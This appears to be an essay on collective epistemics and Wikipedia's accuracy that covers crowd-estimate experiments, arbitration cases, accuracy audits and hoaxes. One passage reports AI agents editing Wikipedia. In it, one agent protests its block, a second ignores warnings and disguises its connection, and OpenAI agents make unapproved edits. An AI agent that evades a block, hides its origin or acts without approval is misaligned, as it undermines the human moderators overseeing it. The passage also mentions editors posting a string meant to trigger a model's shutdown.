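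Zollman accepts in a 2025 review that the benefit of keeping a variety of approaches going depends critically on how hard the problem is. If one treatment is obviously better, individuals will probably find that out anyway, and limiting communication only slows them down. It would therefore be rash to conclude that scientists should stop reading each other's papers.

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) generalises the point, arguing that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. In the paper's model, researchers repeatedly choose among several options, see their own results and their neighbours', and succeed if their chance of choosing the best option approaches 1 over time.

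Researchers who would each find the best option alone can fail to find it together. Suppose a researcher usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes tries one at random. If she does this with probability 1/n at step n, she will keep experimenting indefinitely and, on her own, eventually find the best option. If the probability is 1/n³, she can be expected to make only about 1.2 random trials, however long her career lasts. Now suppose she experiments less when she has more colleagues to learn from, which sounds sensible. She experiments enough when alone, but in a group everyone may cut back so quickly that they all get stuck on the same inferior option.

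In the opposite case, each researcher stubbornly favours one option. They keep returning to their favourites, though less and less often, and otherwise choose whatever has done best so far. Any one of them working alone can get stuck on an inferior option. But if every option has at least one such supporter, the best one always gets a fair trial, its good results spread, and the whole group learns that it is best.

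The thesis does not hold in every form. If each researcher uses a method that finds the best option no matter what the people around her do, a group of such researchers will find it too. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are also sceptical of explanations of real groups in which irrational members produce a rational whole. They suggest treating information cascades as a problem of cooperation. That seems a better description of a reviewer who votes on her own evidence against the crowd, because she accepts a greater risk of being wrong and the people after her benefit.

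A conduct rule that makes each contributor more reasonable may therefore make the group less reliable. The stubborn group succeeds because its members keep trying the options and seeing what happens. If they only argued for their favourites, they would learn nothing about which one was best.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this with people. The researchers divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw either nothing, the average of their group's last estimates, or everybody's earlier estimates. Every group answered two questions under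 each condition. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for estimates within 40 per cent of the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree.

The groups' first guesses were fairly accurate when combined using the geometric mean, which gives very high guesses less weight than the ordinary average does. The true number of murders was 198. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 174, while the ordinary average was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean to judge the groups' accuracy.

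When students saw other people's estimates, their guesses moved much closer together, but the error of the group's combined guess did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. On a scale from 6 (the truth is in the middle of the 12 guesses) to 0 (outside them all), groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Students who saw others' estimates also became more confident compared with those who saw none.

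Suppose, for example, that the true figure is 200 and two people guess 140 and 240, which average 190. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 185 and 195. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but their average is still 190, and the truth no longer lies between them. The average squared error of individual guesses always equals the squared error of their average plus their variance, so if the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individual guesses must be more accurate on average. Each student therefore had good reason to look at the others' guesses, even though the group as a whole gained little or nothing.

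The groups' combined error fell slightly in this experiment, so the result does not quite support the claim Johnson cites it for, that even partial correlation among judges makes a group less accurate. The error may have fallen because the students were shown an ordinary average that was too high, which pulled their mostly low guesses upwards. The greater danger is to an outsider who asks such a group for advice, since she would find close agreement and more confidence without much more accuracy.

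Other studies have found that social influence helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the earlier findings as conflicting and, as its title indicates, traces some of the difference to how people's first guesses are spread. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces an earlier experiment's results in a mathematical model, similarly concludes that whether influence helps depends on how varied and how accurate the group is to begin with, so influence is neither good nor bad in general.

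### What hidden votes can and cannot do

Hidden votes prevent cascades. If eleven reviewers each have separate evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, they reach the right answer about 75 per cent of the time when they vote in turn and in public, and 92 per cent of the time when their ballots are hidden. In Johnson's simulation of a knowledge base run by AI agents, hidden voting improved precision more than any other single component.

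If reviewers have already talked for an hour, a hidden ballot stops them from copying votes but not from repeating what the most persuasive person told them. It is safer to have each reviewer write down a judgment and the evidence for it before the discussion starts. Everyone can then read the evidence and argue about it, which keeps the benefits of criticism that Longino and Peter describe. A reviewer may reasonably dislike this rule, because for the sake of the group she gives up seeing the others' judgments, which would often improve her first guess.

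These rules cannot make the reviewers competent. On the misleading questions in the earlier example, eleven people with hidden ballots are right 8 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for one person. The rules also cannot give the reviewers independent evidence. A community could require each reviewer to cite a different source and have a program enforce this. But if a textbook, a blog post and a help page all copied the outdated manual, three reviewers could follow the rule and still share one mistake. To discover this, somebody would have to trace where the sources got their information, or run the save command.

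## What do Wikipedia's conduct rules decide?

Wikipedia's editors argue in public, under user names, on a "talk" page attached to each article, rather than voting by secret ballot. Suppose two of them disagree about whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1934. The civility rule forbids them to insult each other. Under the guideline "assume good faith", each should treat the other as mistaken, not dishonest, unless there is clear evidence of dishonesty. The three-revert rule generally stops either of them from undoing other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours. Since neither can win by persistence alone, they have to talk until they and any other interested editors reach a consensus.

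Two further policies concern the article itself. Verifiability means that readers must be able to find the chosen date in a reliable published source. The neutral point of view means that the article should represent both dates fairly if reliable sources disagree. Joseph Reagle's book *Good Faith Collaboration* pairs neutrality, as an attitude to claims, with good faith, as an attitude to people. The two fit together well because the article can report that sources differ, so neither editor has to admit defeat.

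But under both policies, editors check the article against publications. If a newspaper once misprinted the date and every later book copied it, the two editors can follow all the rules and agree on the wrong year. If one of them then finds the right year in the engineer's unpublished diary, she can't add it, because Wikipedia also bans "original research", which covers claims that no reliable source has published. So the rules leave out ground-truth verification and also stop contributors from adding what they learn that way until somebody else publishes it.

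### "Verifiability, not truth"

According to Wikipedia's "Verifiable but not false" essay, the verifiability policy for years included the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". The reasoning is clearest in a draft rewording on Wikipedia, which tells editors not to add anything unverifiable, however convinced they are that it is true. This is sensible advice for a site that anyone can edit. Two strangers who disagree about the bridge cannot settle the matter by comparing how certain they are, and neither knows whether the other is a civil engineer, but both can check what a book says.

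Outsiders misread the sentence as meaning that Wikipedia did not care about truth, and the word "threshold" could suggest that a source was enough to justify including any claim. According to the essay, both readings are wrong. If five reliable sources repeat a mistake, editors who know about it should not repeat it a sixth time.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy has since dropped that definition. In April 2024 it required all material in articles to be verifiable. Quotations, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, also needed a citation to a reliable source that "directly supports" them. The draft rewording had added that verifiability does not guarantee inclusion, so editors may agree to leave out a sourced claim that they believe is false.

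Wikipedia editors must provide sources, but they have no corresponding duty to find out whether a sourced claim is false. Reagle distinguishes three levels of Wikipedia rule: policies; guidelines, which allow more exceptions; and essays, which have no authority. The demand for a source is a policy, while the demand that content also fit the known facts appears in essays such as "Verifiability, and truth".

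### The ladder to the Arbitration Committee

If the two editors still cannot agree about the bridge, they can take the dispute to other people. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) describes the steps as they stood at the time. The editors could ask a volunteer for a third opinion, invite comments from anyone interested, or go to mediation if both agreed. The last resort was the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that can ban people from an article, a subject or the whole site.

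Volunteers on the lower steps could discuss the bridge's date but could not impose an answer. The arbitrators, who could impose penalties, did not rule on dates.

Until 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales decided whom to ban, a job he disliked. That October he asked a mailing list for ideas, and a Brooklyn lawyer named Alex Roshuk proposed a simplified version of commercial arbitration. Another member protested that the goal was to make an encyclopedia, "not a judicial system". The planners of the new Arbitration Committee quickly decided that it would not hear disputes about whether an article was true. In its first decision, in February 2004, the Committee found that an editor had behaved inappropriately "on a consistent and excessive basis".

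Hoffman and Mehra illustrate the result with a dispute over whether Charles Darwin's article should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809. Editors held two polls, called in outside editors, requested mediation and finally went to arbitration, where they submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors from the site for a month for failing to cooperate, barred one of them from articles about Darwin or Lincoln, and thanked a third person for counselling one of the banned editors. They did not decide whether the article should mention the shared birthday, and everyone else was free to keep arguing about it.

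Leaving the question open did not make anything less accurate, because nobody doubted the dates. Whether to mention a coincidence is the kind of editorial choice for which any result of a fair procedure is acceptable.

### What the arbitrators punished

To see whether this case was typical, Hoffman and Mehra collected the 283 arbitration cases that closed between January 2005 and September 2007. They excluded 15, most of which had been settled or dismissed. For the other 268, they recorded what misconduct the Committee found and how it responded. They found no sign that the arbitrators had judged anything other than conduct.

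The most common finding was anti-social behaviour, such as harassment, insults or vandalism, which appeared in 65 per cent of cases. In 47 per cent, someone had fought over an article by repeatedly reverting it or had otherwise ignored consensus. Violations of the editing policies appeared in 42 per cent. These are the offences most closely related to content, and they include slanting an article, misusing citations and writing about a subject in which one has a personal stake. In 28 per cent of cases, an editor had used extra accounts or recruited friends to pose as independent supporters.

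Hoffman and Mehra then used a regression model to estimate how each kind of misconduct affected the penalty. The Committee had about a 16 per cent chance of banning somebody from the whole site in a case with average findings, but only a 6 per cent chance if the sole misconduct was a violation of the editing policies. The chance was around 21 per cent for either anti-social behaviour or impersonation, and 38 per cent for both together. Editing violations were the only finding that significantly lowered the chance of a site ban.

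Editors whose only misconduct was breaking the editing policies had a 56 per cent chance of a warning or probation. Such violations also made the Committee more likely to bar an editor from a whole subject, and failing to be neutral raised that likelihood most. So the arbitrators tended to warn editors who slanted articles or bar them from the subject, and were more likely to remove editors from Wikipedia if they harassed people or faked allies.

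Hoffman and Mehra explain this as a way of sorting contributors. Wikipedia needs people who care enough about an article to fight over it, and even someone who edits badly has shown that he wants to edit. The Committee therefore "weeds in" quarrelsome editors who might still be useful, and weeds out those who make Wikipedia unbearable or deceive others about their identity. On this view, Wikipedia leaves disputes unresolved on purpose, because continuing disagreement keeps people working on the articles.

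Their argument for weeding out comes from game theory. Suppose each contributor prefers to push his own agenda whatever the others do, but benefits as more of the others hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Cooperation can still benefit those who practise it if there are enough of them, and in a community that anyone can join, whether there are enough may depend on their share of the total. If 60 of 100 contributors cooperate and the Committee removes 20 of the others, the cooperators' share rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

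Weeding in is a different problem, more like that of two people who want to meet in New York but have not agreed where. They have no reason to cheat each other and only need something to guide them to the same place. A published ruling on acceptable editing can do this for Wikipedia's editors.

This account seems convincing to me on how Wikipedia keeps its volunteers, but less so on why its articles are fairly accurate, which Hoffman and Mehra also want to explain. They recorded misconduct and penalties, but not whether the disputed articles were accurate before or after the Committee stepped in. Their results therefore don't show whether the sorting improved the articles a great deal or hardly at all.

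### A hard test: the history of Jews in Poland

The Darwin–Lincoln dispute was an easy case for arbitrators who avoid ruling on content. A much harder one, about facts on a subject where errors matter, began in February 2023, when the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published "Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust". According to JTA's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, they accused a group of editors of gaming the site's rules to add content that absolved Poland of blame for antisemitism and for Jewish suffering during the Holocaust.

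All Israel News reported that the Committee took the paper seriously enough to open a case without waiting for a referral. But the Committee limited the case to "the conduct of named parties", according to The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. The Committee issued its decision on 20 May. Bri (2023) reports in *World War II and the history of Jews in Poland final decision* that the Committee acknowledged the paper as the reason for the case but declined to rule on the history or the paper's claims.

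The arbitrators barred three editors from the subject and allowed them to appeal after a year. Two faced accusations of distortion. The third, according to JTA, had tried to correct the distortions and was barred for being uncivil.

Because the Committee judged only behaviour, neither Grabowski and Klein's supporters nor the accused editors can cite its ruling to settle whether those editors falsified history. This is a poor outcome for both sides, and especially for any editor who was wrongly accused, since the only body with the power to judge the case has declined to say so. Bri notes that the findings also gave credit for good conduct, such as helping to find consensus on difficult issues, but this does not answer the accusation.

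The penalties followed the pattern that Hoffman and Mehra found in much older cases. A majority voted against banning one of the accused editors from the whole site, despite finding that he had repeatedly broken the conduct rules. The Committee did block one party from all of Wikipedia while the case was open, because that party was another user secretly editing under a new name.

The case did partly involve content, however. One of the principles the Committee applied concerned the manipulation of sources, and enforcing it requires checking those sources.

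The Committee also tightened the rules on sources for the whole subject, as it announced on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*. The new restriction favours peer-reviewed articles, academic books from reputable publishers and articles from reputable institutions. If someone removes any other kind of source, nobody may put it back until editors agree to it. Like the source-label rule in the experiment on shared agent memory, this depends on the labels being good. It probably keeps out more false claims than true ones, since scholars have usually checked more than pamphleteers have. But it will also keep out an accurate newspaper report if one stubborn editor objects, and it doesn't stop an editor from citing a respectable academic book for something the book does not contain.

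Klein told JTA that the decision "entirely missed the mark", and summed up its message as "There's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." That is a little unfair to the Committee, which had just removed two of the accused editors from the subject. Her main complaint, that Wikipedia has no suitable way of dealing with propaganda, has some merit. A propagandist can stay polite for years, while an editor who has to keep correcting the same falsehood may lose her temper. If that happens often in a subject, politeness there becomes evidence against a claim, and enforcing civility removes the people who are right. The Committee chose not to find out whether this happened here.

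### Why not let the arbitrators decide?

The Committee is badly equipped to rule on facts rather than on conduct. Arbitrators are volunteers, and at the time of Hoffman and Mehra's study they did not have to tell anyone, including each other, who they were. Even a panel that knew enough about wartime Poland would also have to handle disputes on subjects like homeopathy, a Honda sports car and the Kennedy family, which Hoffman and Mehra cite. Mark Pellegrini, an arbitrator at the time, said the policy was to "sanction bad behavior, and let the community take care of the articles".

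Another reason would apply even to quite good judges. Binding rulings would make all editors rely on one shared source, and its mistakes would remain however many people later worked on the articles. If the question stays open, an editor who arrives next year with better evidence can still change the article. Hoffman and Mehra add that settling disputes from above would remove people's motive to keep improving the articles, and that banning bad editors would shrink the group that does most of the work.

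Some Wikipedians want even more restraint. One user reported that the only candidates who won election to the Dutch Wikipedia's arbitration committee were those who opposed even looking at an accused person's edits. Others find the existing restraint maddening. One complained to fellow editors that Wikipedia enforces its conduct policies while "policies about content are not enforced".

Klein suggested, according to JTA, that Wikipedia consult professional historians. This would deal with the problem of competence, but on such a bitter subject the choice of historians would probably become the next dispute. A more modest change would avoid both problems. Arbitrators could check whether a book supports the sentence that cites it, which they can do without training in Polish history. I think a committee that did this routinely would catch some distortions without ruling on what happened, though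 it would take the volunteers a great deal of time.

The case for leaving content to the community also assumes that the community includes people who know the subject and have the energy to keep checking the content. That assumption is more plausible for Darwin than for an obscure village in wartime Poland, and it becomes a little less plausible for a subject each time the arbitrators bar a knowledgeable editor for incivility.

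### Contributors that are never rude by accident

An AI agent can easily be patient and polite and format its citations neatly. TomWikiAssist, which promised to verify its sources and was then blocked by Wikipedia's editors in March 2026, did well by these standards. The Wikipedian considered its article on Long Bets a competent summary, good enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles noticed it because the writing sounded machine-generated.

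After the block, the agent argued on its blog that its edits had "cited verifiable sources", as 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports. In its civility complaint, it alleged that one editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots. Editors had also posted a string of characters designed to shut the agent down by triggering safety features in Claude, the language model it ran on. The agent called this harassment. According to Gizmodo, its operator later said he "might have suggested" that it write about its experiences, so it is unclear how much of the protest was the agent's own idea.

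The complaint was not an absurd reading of the civility policy, though people wrote that policy with other people in mind. But someone could uphold the complaint, or the block, without knowing whether any sentence about Long Bets was correct. The same was true of the block on a second suspected agent, which editors reported on 19 March. That account had ignored warnings and disguised where it was connecting from. Both accounts were blocked because they were taken to be agents, even though the first had been courteous and open and the second had been neither.

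The next day, English Wikipedia made this explicit by adopting a broader ban on using language models to write or rewrite articles. An editor applying the ban has to work out where a sentence came from. If the author doesn't disclose that, it is at least as hard to tell as whether the sentence is true.

The best argument for the rule is that it saves labour. Data Phoenix describes volunteers dealing with a flood of machine-written drafts, which ranged from gibberish to plausible text full of hallucinations. Properly checking the footnotes on a page that a model wrote in seconds can take an afternoon. If most such drafts contain claims that their sources do not support, deleting them unread loses little and saves volunteers the checking. The loss grows as models become more accurate, because the rule applies to correct and false drafts alike.

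It also gives agents, or their operators, a reason to hide. The Wikipedian worries less about TomWikiAssist, which admitted what it was, than about an agent that never admits it and quietly edits one article at a time. Concealment does not always harm readers, though. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the unapproved edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents in October 2026 broke its rules but did not misinform the public, because they were not on pages that general readers see.

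Jimmy Wales gave a simpler reason for keeping AI out when he spoke to the news agency AFP in June 2026. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales thought newer models hallucinated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly, he said, "because you can't really trust it enough". His reason is a belief about how often models are wrong, not how they behave, and checking a sample of their edits could show whether that belief still holds. Wales did see a use for agents in alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. A person would still open the source and decide what to write.

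## How accurate is Wikipedia, and what makes it so?

Researchers and journalists have checked samples of Wikipedia articles for more than twenty years, usually by asking experts to count the mistakes. The journal *Nature* published the best-known count in December 2005. It sent experts articles on 42 scientific topics from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, and tried to hide which was which. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept. *Nature* concluded that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy.

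Britannica called the study "fatally flawed". It complained that some experts had read excerpts, or texts stitched together from several articles, and that nobody had checked whether the experts were right. It also argued that many of the supposed errors were differences of editorial opinion, and that even on *Nature*'s figures Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica. *Nature* replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that any mistakes by the experts would not have favoured either. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make the figure of four errors per article reliable. The study also covered only 42 scientific topics, so it is weak evidence of Wikipedia's accuracy on subjects such as villages, pop groups or medieval dukes.

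Later checks mostly matched *Nature*'s results. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared Wikipedia's biographies of 25 Americans with those in two other reference works. He found names and dates surprisingly accurate, though the articles often failed to separate important details from trivial ones. In 2007 the German magazine *c't* examined 56 topics in four digital encyclopedias and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2018) cites an earlier review that reached a similar conclusion, except on some topics such as health.

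### Contradictions and empty footnotes

Experts cannot read millions of articles, so recent audits use language models for much of the searching. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for places where English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 single facts at random from a November 2024 copy. For each fact, an AI agent called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting information. It flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3 per cent of the sample. With 99 per cent confidence, the rate for the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6 and 5 per cent, not counting any contradictions CLAIRE missed.

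This differs from the share of facts that are false. When two pages disagree, the sampled fact may be the correct one. A search for contradictions will also miss a false statement if nothing elsewhere in Wikipedia bears on it.

One of the contradictions concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table on another page dated the title to 1492. The example comes from a dataset published in 2021, and The Signpost noted in December 2025 that nobody had yet corrected the error. The contradiction could have arisen without anyone breaking a conduct rule, simply because the people who edited each page had never read the other.

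CLAIRE also helped eight experienced editors find about 65 per cent more contradictions per hour than they found with search engines and other tools of their choice. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, since the hard part of finding a contradiction is knowing which other page to open.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked sources on a much larger scale. They split the sentences of 1,485 biographies into separate claims. For nearly 100,000 claims whose footnotes led to a source anyone can read online, they used a language model to check whether the source supported the claim. About 27 per cent of these claims were unsupported.

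Editors may sometimes have taken the claim from a printed book that the researchers could not check, or put the right footnote on the next sentence. The judgments are also rough. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but agreement between people was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, a reader who clicks on a footnote in a Wikipedia biography should not be surprised if the cited source doesn't contain the claim.

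More than two thirds of the articles that Wiki Education's detector flagged as AI-written failed the source check. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from Walden and colleagues, because Wiki Education counted articles rather than claims and did not check a comparison group of unflagged articles. But Wiki Education also reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed, which is far worse than the one claim in four that Walden and colleagues found.

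Wiki Education now asks anyone whose text the detector flags to quote the passage that supports each claim before putting the text back. By mid-2026, according to Wiki Education, the detector was flagging just over 10 per cent of the content that its students added, down from a peak in spring 2025. Its update includes no new figure for failed source checks, and the organisation has no good way to tell how much AI-written text the detector misses. During the clean-up, staff proposed deleting some articles because their content was entirely hallucinated, but other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the proposals.

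Some bad footnotes are much easier to spot. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, by the Wikipedia editor Polygnotus (2026), describes citations with properly formatted numbers from PubMed, a medical research database. The numbers belong to real papers, so a catalogue search would find them. But one of the papers, cited in an article about a fish, is a 1975 study of lorazepam and sexual disorders. Presumably nobody had read the title, which makes it obvious that the paper has nothing to do with the fish.

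### An encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, on 27 October 2025. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles or discuss them with other contributors. Grokipedia is a poor test of what happens without Wikipedia's community and rules, because much of its text came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 per cent of the articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia, and that these were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals.

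In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked Grokipedia's accuracy on 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia topics. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them first with Wikipedia and then with selected reputable websites. They did the same for their own encyclopedia, also called LLMpedia, which a small OpenAI model wrote entirely from memory.

| Encyclopedia and evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Evidence insufficient |
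|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia, checked against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| LLMpedia, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Grokipedia, checked against other websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| LLMpedia, checked against other websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

Surprisingly, a model with no sources did better than one that seems to have had Wikipedia's text to work from. But Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, so they may have contained more obscure details that are harder to confirm. The figures for contradicted claims are the least reliable. A person who rechecked 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, counted only 24 contradictions, compared with the model's 33.

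We cannot tell from the study whether Grokipedia is less accurate than Wikipedia. One test used Wikipedia as the standard, so any Wikipedia mistake that Grokipedia had corrected would have counted against Grokipedia. The other test did not include Wikipedia.

Most other comparisons concern sources. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia but that a smaller share of them are reliable, judged partly by Wikipedia editors' own ratings. It also found that Grokipedia relies more on academic sources. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which matched articles on the same topics, found that Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 69 per cent of 1,000 pairs of heavily revised articles and in 88 per cent of 200 pairs on core topics. Both may be right, since the first covers Grokipedia as a whole and the second covers prominent topics. Citations also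 have to support the text, and PolitiFact found a Grokipedia article on a military concept that cited the wrong chapter of the right book.

Grokipedia also handles complaints differently from Wikipedia. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta describes finding in her own Grokipedia entry the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She reported it through the suggestion box, and the correction came about two weeks later. On Wikipedia, she points out, she could have presented her evidence to other people and appealed if they rejected it. That is an advantage of Wikipedia's procedures, although its error about the Duke of Châtellerault has gone uncorrected for longer than two weeks.

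### How long do hoaxes last?

Other falsehoods on Wikipedia are deliberate. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Trusted volunteers check new articles, and they had checked 80 per cent of them within an hour of their creation. Editors flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check and 92 per cent within a day, but 1 per cent lasted more than a year.

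Hoaxes that survived the first day were much more likely to last, with a 50 per cent chance of remaining for at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of remaining for another year. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, had official "good article" status for about five years before someone exposed the hoax in 2012. These figures probably make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they can't include hoaxes that nobody has found. They also leave out false sentences in articles about real subjects.

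Kumar and colleagues then compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and had at least five views a day, with genuine articles and with failed hoaxes, which patrollers had caught. The successful hoaxes looked more like ordinary Wikipedia articles than the failed ones did. A typical successful hoax had 11 links to other articles, almost as many as a genuine article's 12, while a typical failed hoax had none. Successful hoaxes were also longer than genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) also found that hoaxes differed in appearance from genuine articles, but that they contained a similar number of links.

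Patrollers seem to have relied on these superficial signs both when they accepted hoaxes and when they flagged genuine articles. The genuine articles they wrongly flagged as hoaxes had fewer links and less formatting than the successful hoaxes. Ordinary readers were no better at ignoring the formatting. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a genuine article and asked which was which, without letting them follow links or search the web. The participants chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

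Other features were harder to fake. The pages that a hoax linked to were less likely to link to one another than those a genuine article linked to. Before the article existed, other articles had mentioned 60 per cent of genuine subjects but only 40 per cent of successful hoaxes, and some of those mentions looked planted. The first mention came from someone who was not logged in for 45 per cent of hoaxes, compared with 19 per cent of genuine articles. Accounts less than an hour old created a quarter of successful hoaxes, but only about 3 per cent of genuine articles.

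A program that combined such clues picked out the hoaxes with 91 per cent accuracy when half the articles were hoaxes. So a record of behaviour can be good evidence about truth when the writer of a falsehood meant to deceive. But hoaxes are rare. Suppose one new article in a thousand is a hoax and the program is right 91 per cent of the time about hoaxes and genuine articles alike. It would flag about 91 articles in every thousand, at most one of them a hoax, and someone would still have to check them all. The clues would also be little help in finding an honest mistake by an editor with ten years' experience.

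### A novelist, a Scots speaker and the Croatian press

An editor known as Zhemao spent ten years on Chinese Wikipedia writing more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia, and made up much of their content. She wrote about princes, battles and a great silver mine at Kashin, with details of its soil and refining methods. Kashin is a real town, but it had no such mine. Her articles cited sources, and editors gave one, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, the site's highest quality rating. Another editor gave her an award in early 2022.

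Zhemao was courteous and productive, and she provided footnotes, so people could easily see her following those rules. She secretly broke others by using at least four extra accounts to support her edits, and she falsely claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University. Editors generally checked that she cited proper sources and hadn't copied them, but they assumed in good faith that obscure Russian books said what she claimed.

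A Chinese novelist called Yifan discovered the fraud in 2022 while researching a book. He noticed that the Russian versions of her articles were much shorter or missing. He asked Russian speakers to check her references, and they found that some cited pages or editions that did not exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mines. The rule requiring sources had not kept the silver mine out of Wikipedia, but it meant that Yifan had references to check.

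The main author of Scots Wikipedia was an American teenager who could not speak Scots. He wrote more than 20,000 articles by taking English text and replacing words with the help of a dictionary. He worked hard, meant well and deceived nobody, and he had become an administrator. In August 2020 a reader posted on Reddit that the articles were not in Scots. Checking sources would not have revealed this, because an article about a river can have its facts right even if its language is nonsense. Finding the problem took someone who knew Scots, and too few of the site's editors did.

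For most of the 2010s, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and enforced its rules. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and the administrators blocked editors who objected. They used the ordinary procedures for blocking disruptive people, so someone who looked only at the log might have thought the community was well run and had a few troublemakers. Former editors and the Croatian press exposed the bias in 2013, and the education minister told students not to use the site, but the group kept control until about 2020. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment that confirmed the critics' claims.

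More discussion among the remaining editors would probably not have helped, because the administrators had driven out many who disagreed. In all three cases, outsiders or readers with independent knowledge of the subject pointed out the problems.

### What produces the accuracy?

If the right people have to be checking an article, articles should be better when their editors disagree. In 2019 Feng Shi and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia. They estimated editors' politics from whether they mainly edited conservative or liberal articles, then compared the mix of editors with each article's quality. Teams balanced between the two sides produced better articles than teams that leaned one way, most clearly on political subjects. The balanced teams also had longer discussions, in which they paid more attention to Wikipedia's policies.

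*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) mentions this pattern in its survey of Wikipedia research and explains that editors normally judge an article's quality by its completeness, writing, references and compliance with policy. Zhemao's prize-winning article did well on such measures. So the finding is at best indirect evidence about accuracy. It is also a correlation, and important subjects may attract both a wider range of editors and more careful work.

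Civility may help keep such mixed teams together, but the evidence here is observational. In 2023, Ivan Smirnov and colleagues studied 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of editors in six languages. After receiving a toxic comment, editors each lost between half a day and two days of activity in the short term, and they were more likely to leave altogether. The comments may not be the cause, because people in the middle of a bitter dispute may be about to give up anyway, and poor edits may both attract insults and lead an editor to leave.

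Even if insults drive people away, articles become less accurate only if those people would have corrected mistakes. A vandal's departure helps, but if the only editor who reads Russian leaves, a false article about a silver mine may go uncorrected for ten years. Hoffman and Mehra's account of arbitration also depends on this link between who leaves and how accurate the articles are.

Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut reported in 2008 that adding editors improved an article only if they coordinated well, for instance by letting a few people do most of the work. Otherwise, more editors made it worse. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes with more views per day tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and some hoaxes survived more than 10,000 views, presumably because most readers were not checking.

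Few people are available to check Wikipedia's articles. About 40,000 people make at least five edits a month to English Wikipedia, which had 6.6 million articles in January 2023. That is about 165 articles per active editor, though these editors don't spread their work evenly. Wiki Education says its programmes bring in about 19 per cent of the site's new active editors, so a change in how it trains them could affect much of what new editors write.

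Conduct rules can also affect accuracy directly, by keeping out false content regardless of who is watching. An enforced ban on fake supporting accounts does this, because hoaxers have more use for such accounts than honest editors do. Patrolling catches many crude hoaxes, even when patrollers judge mainly by appearance. Civility has no obvious direct effect, because false claims are no more likely to be rude than true ones. If it makes articles more accurate, it probably does so by keeping editors who know the subject and are willing to look things up.

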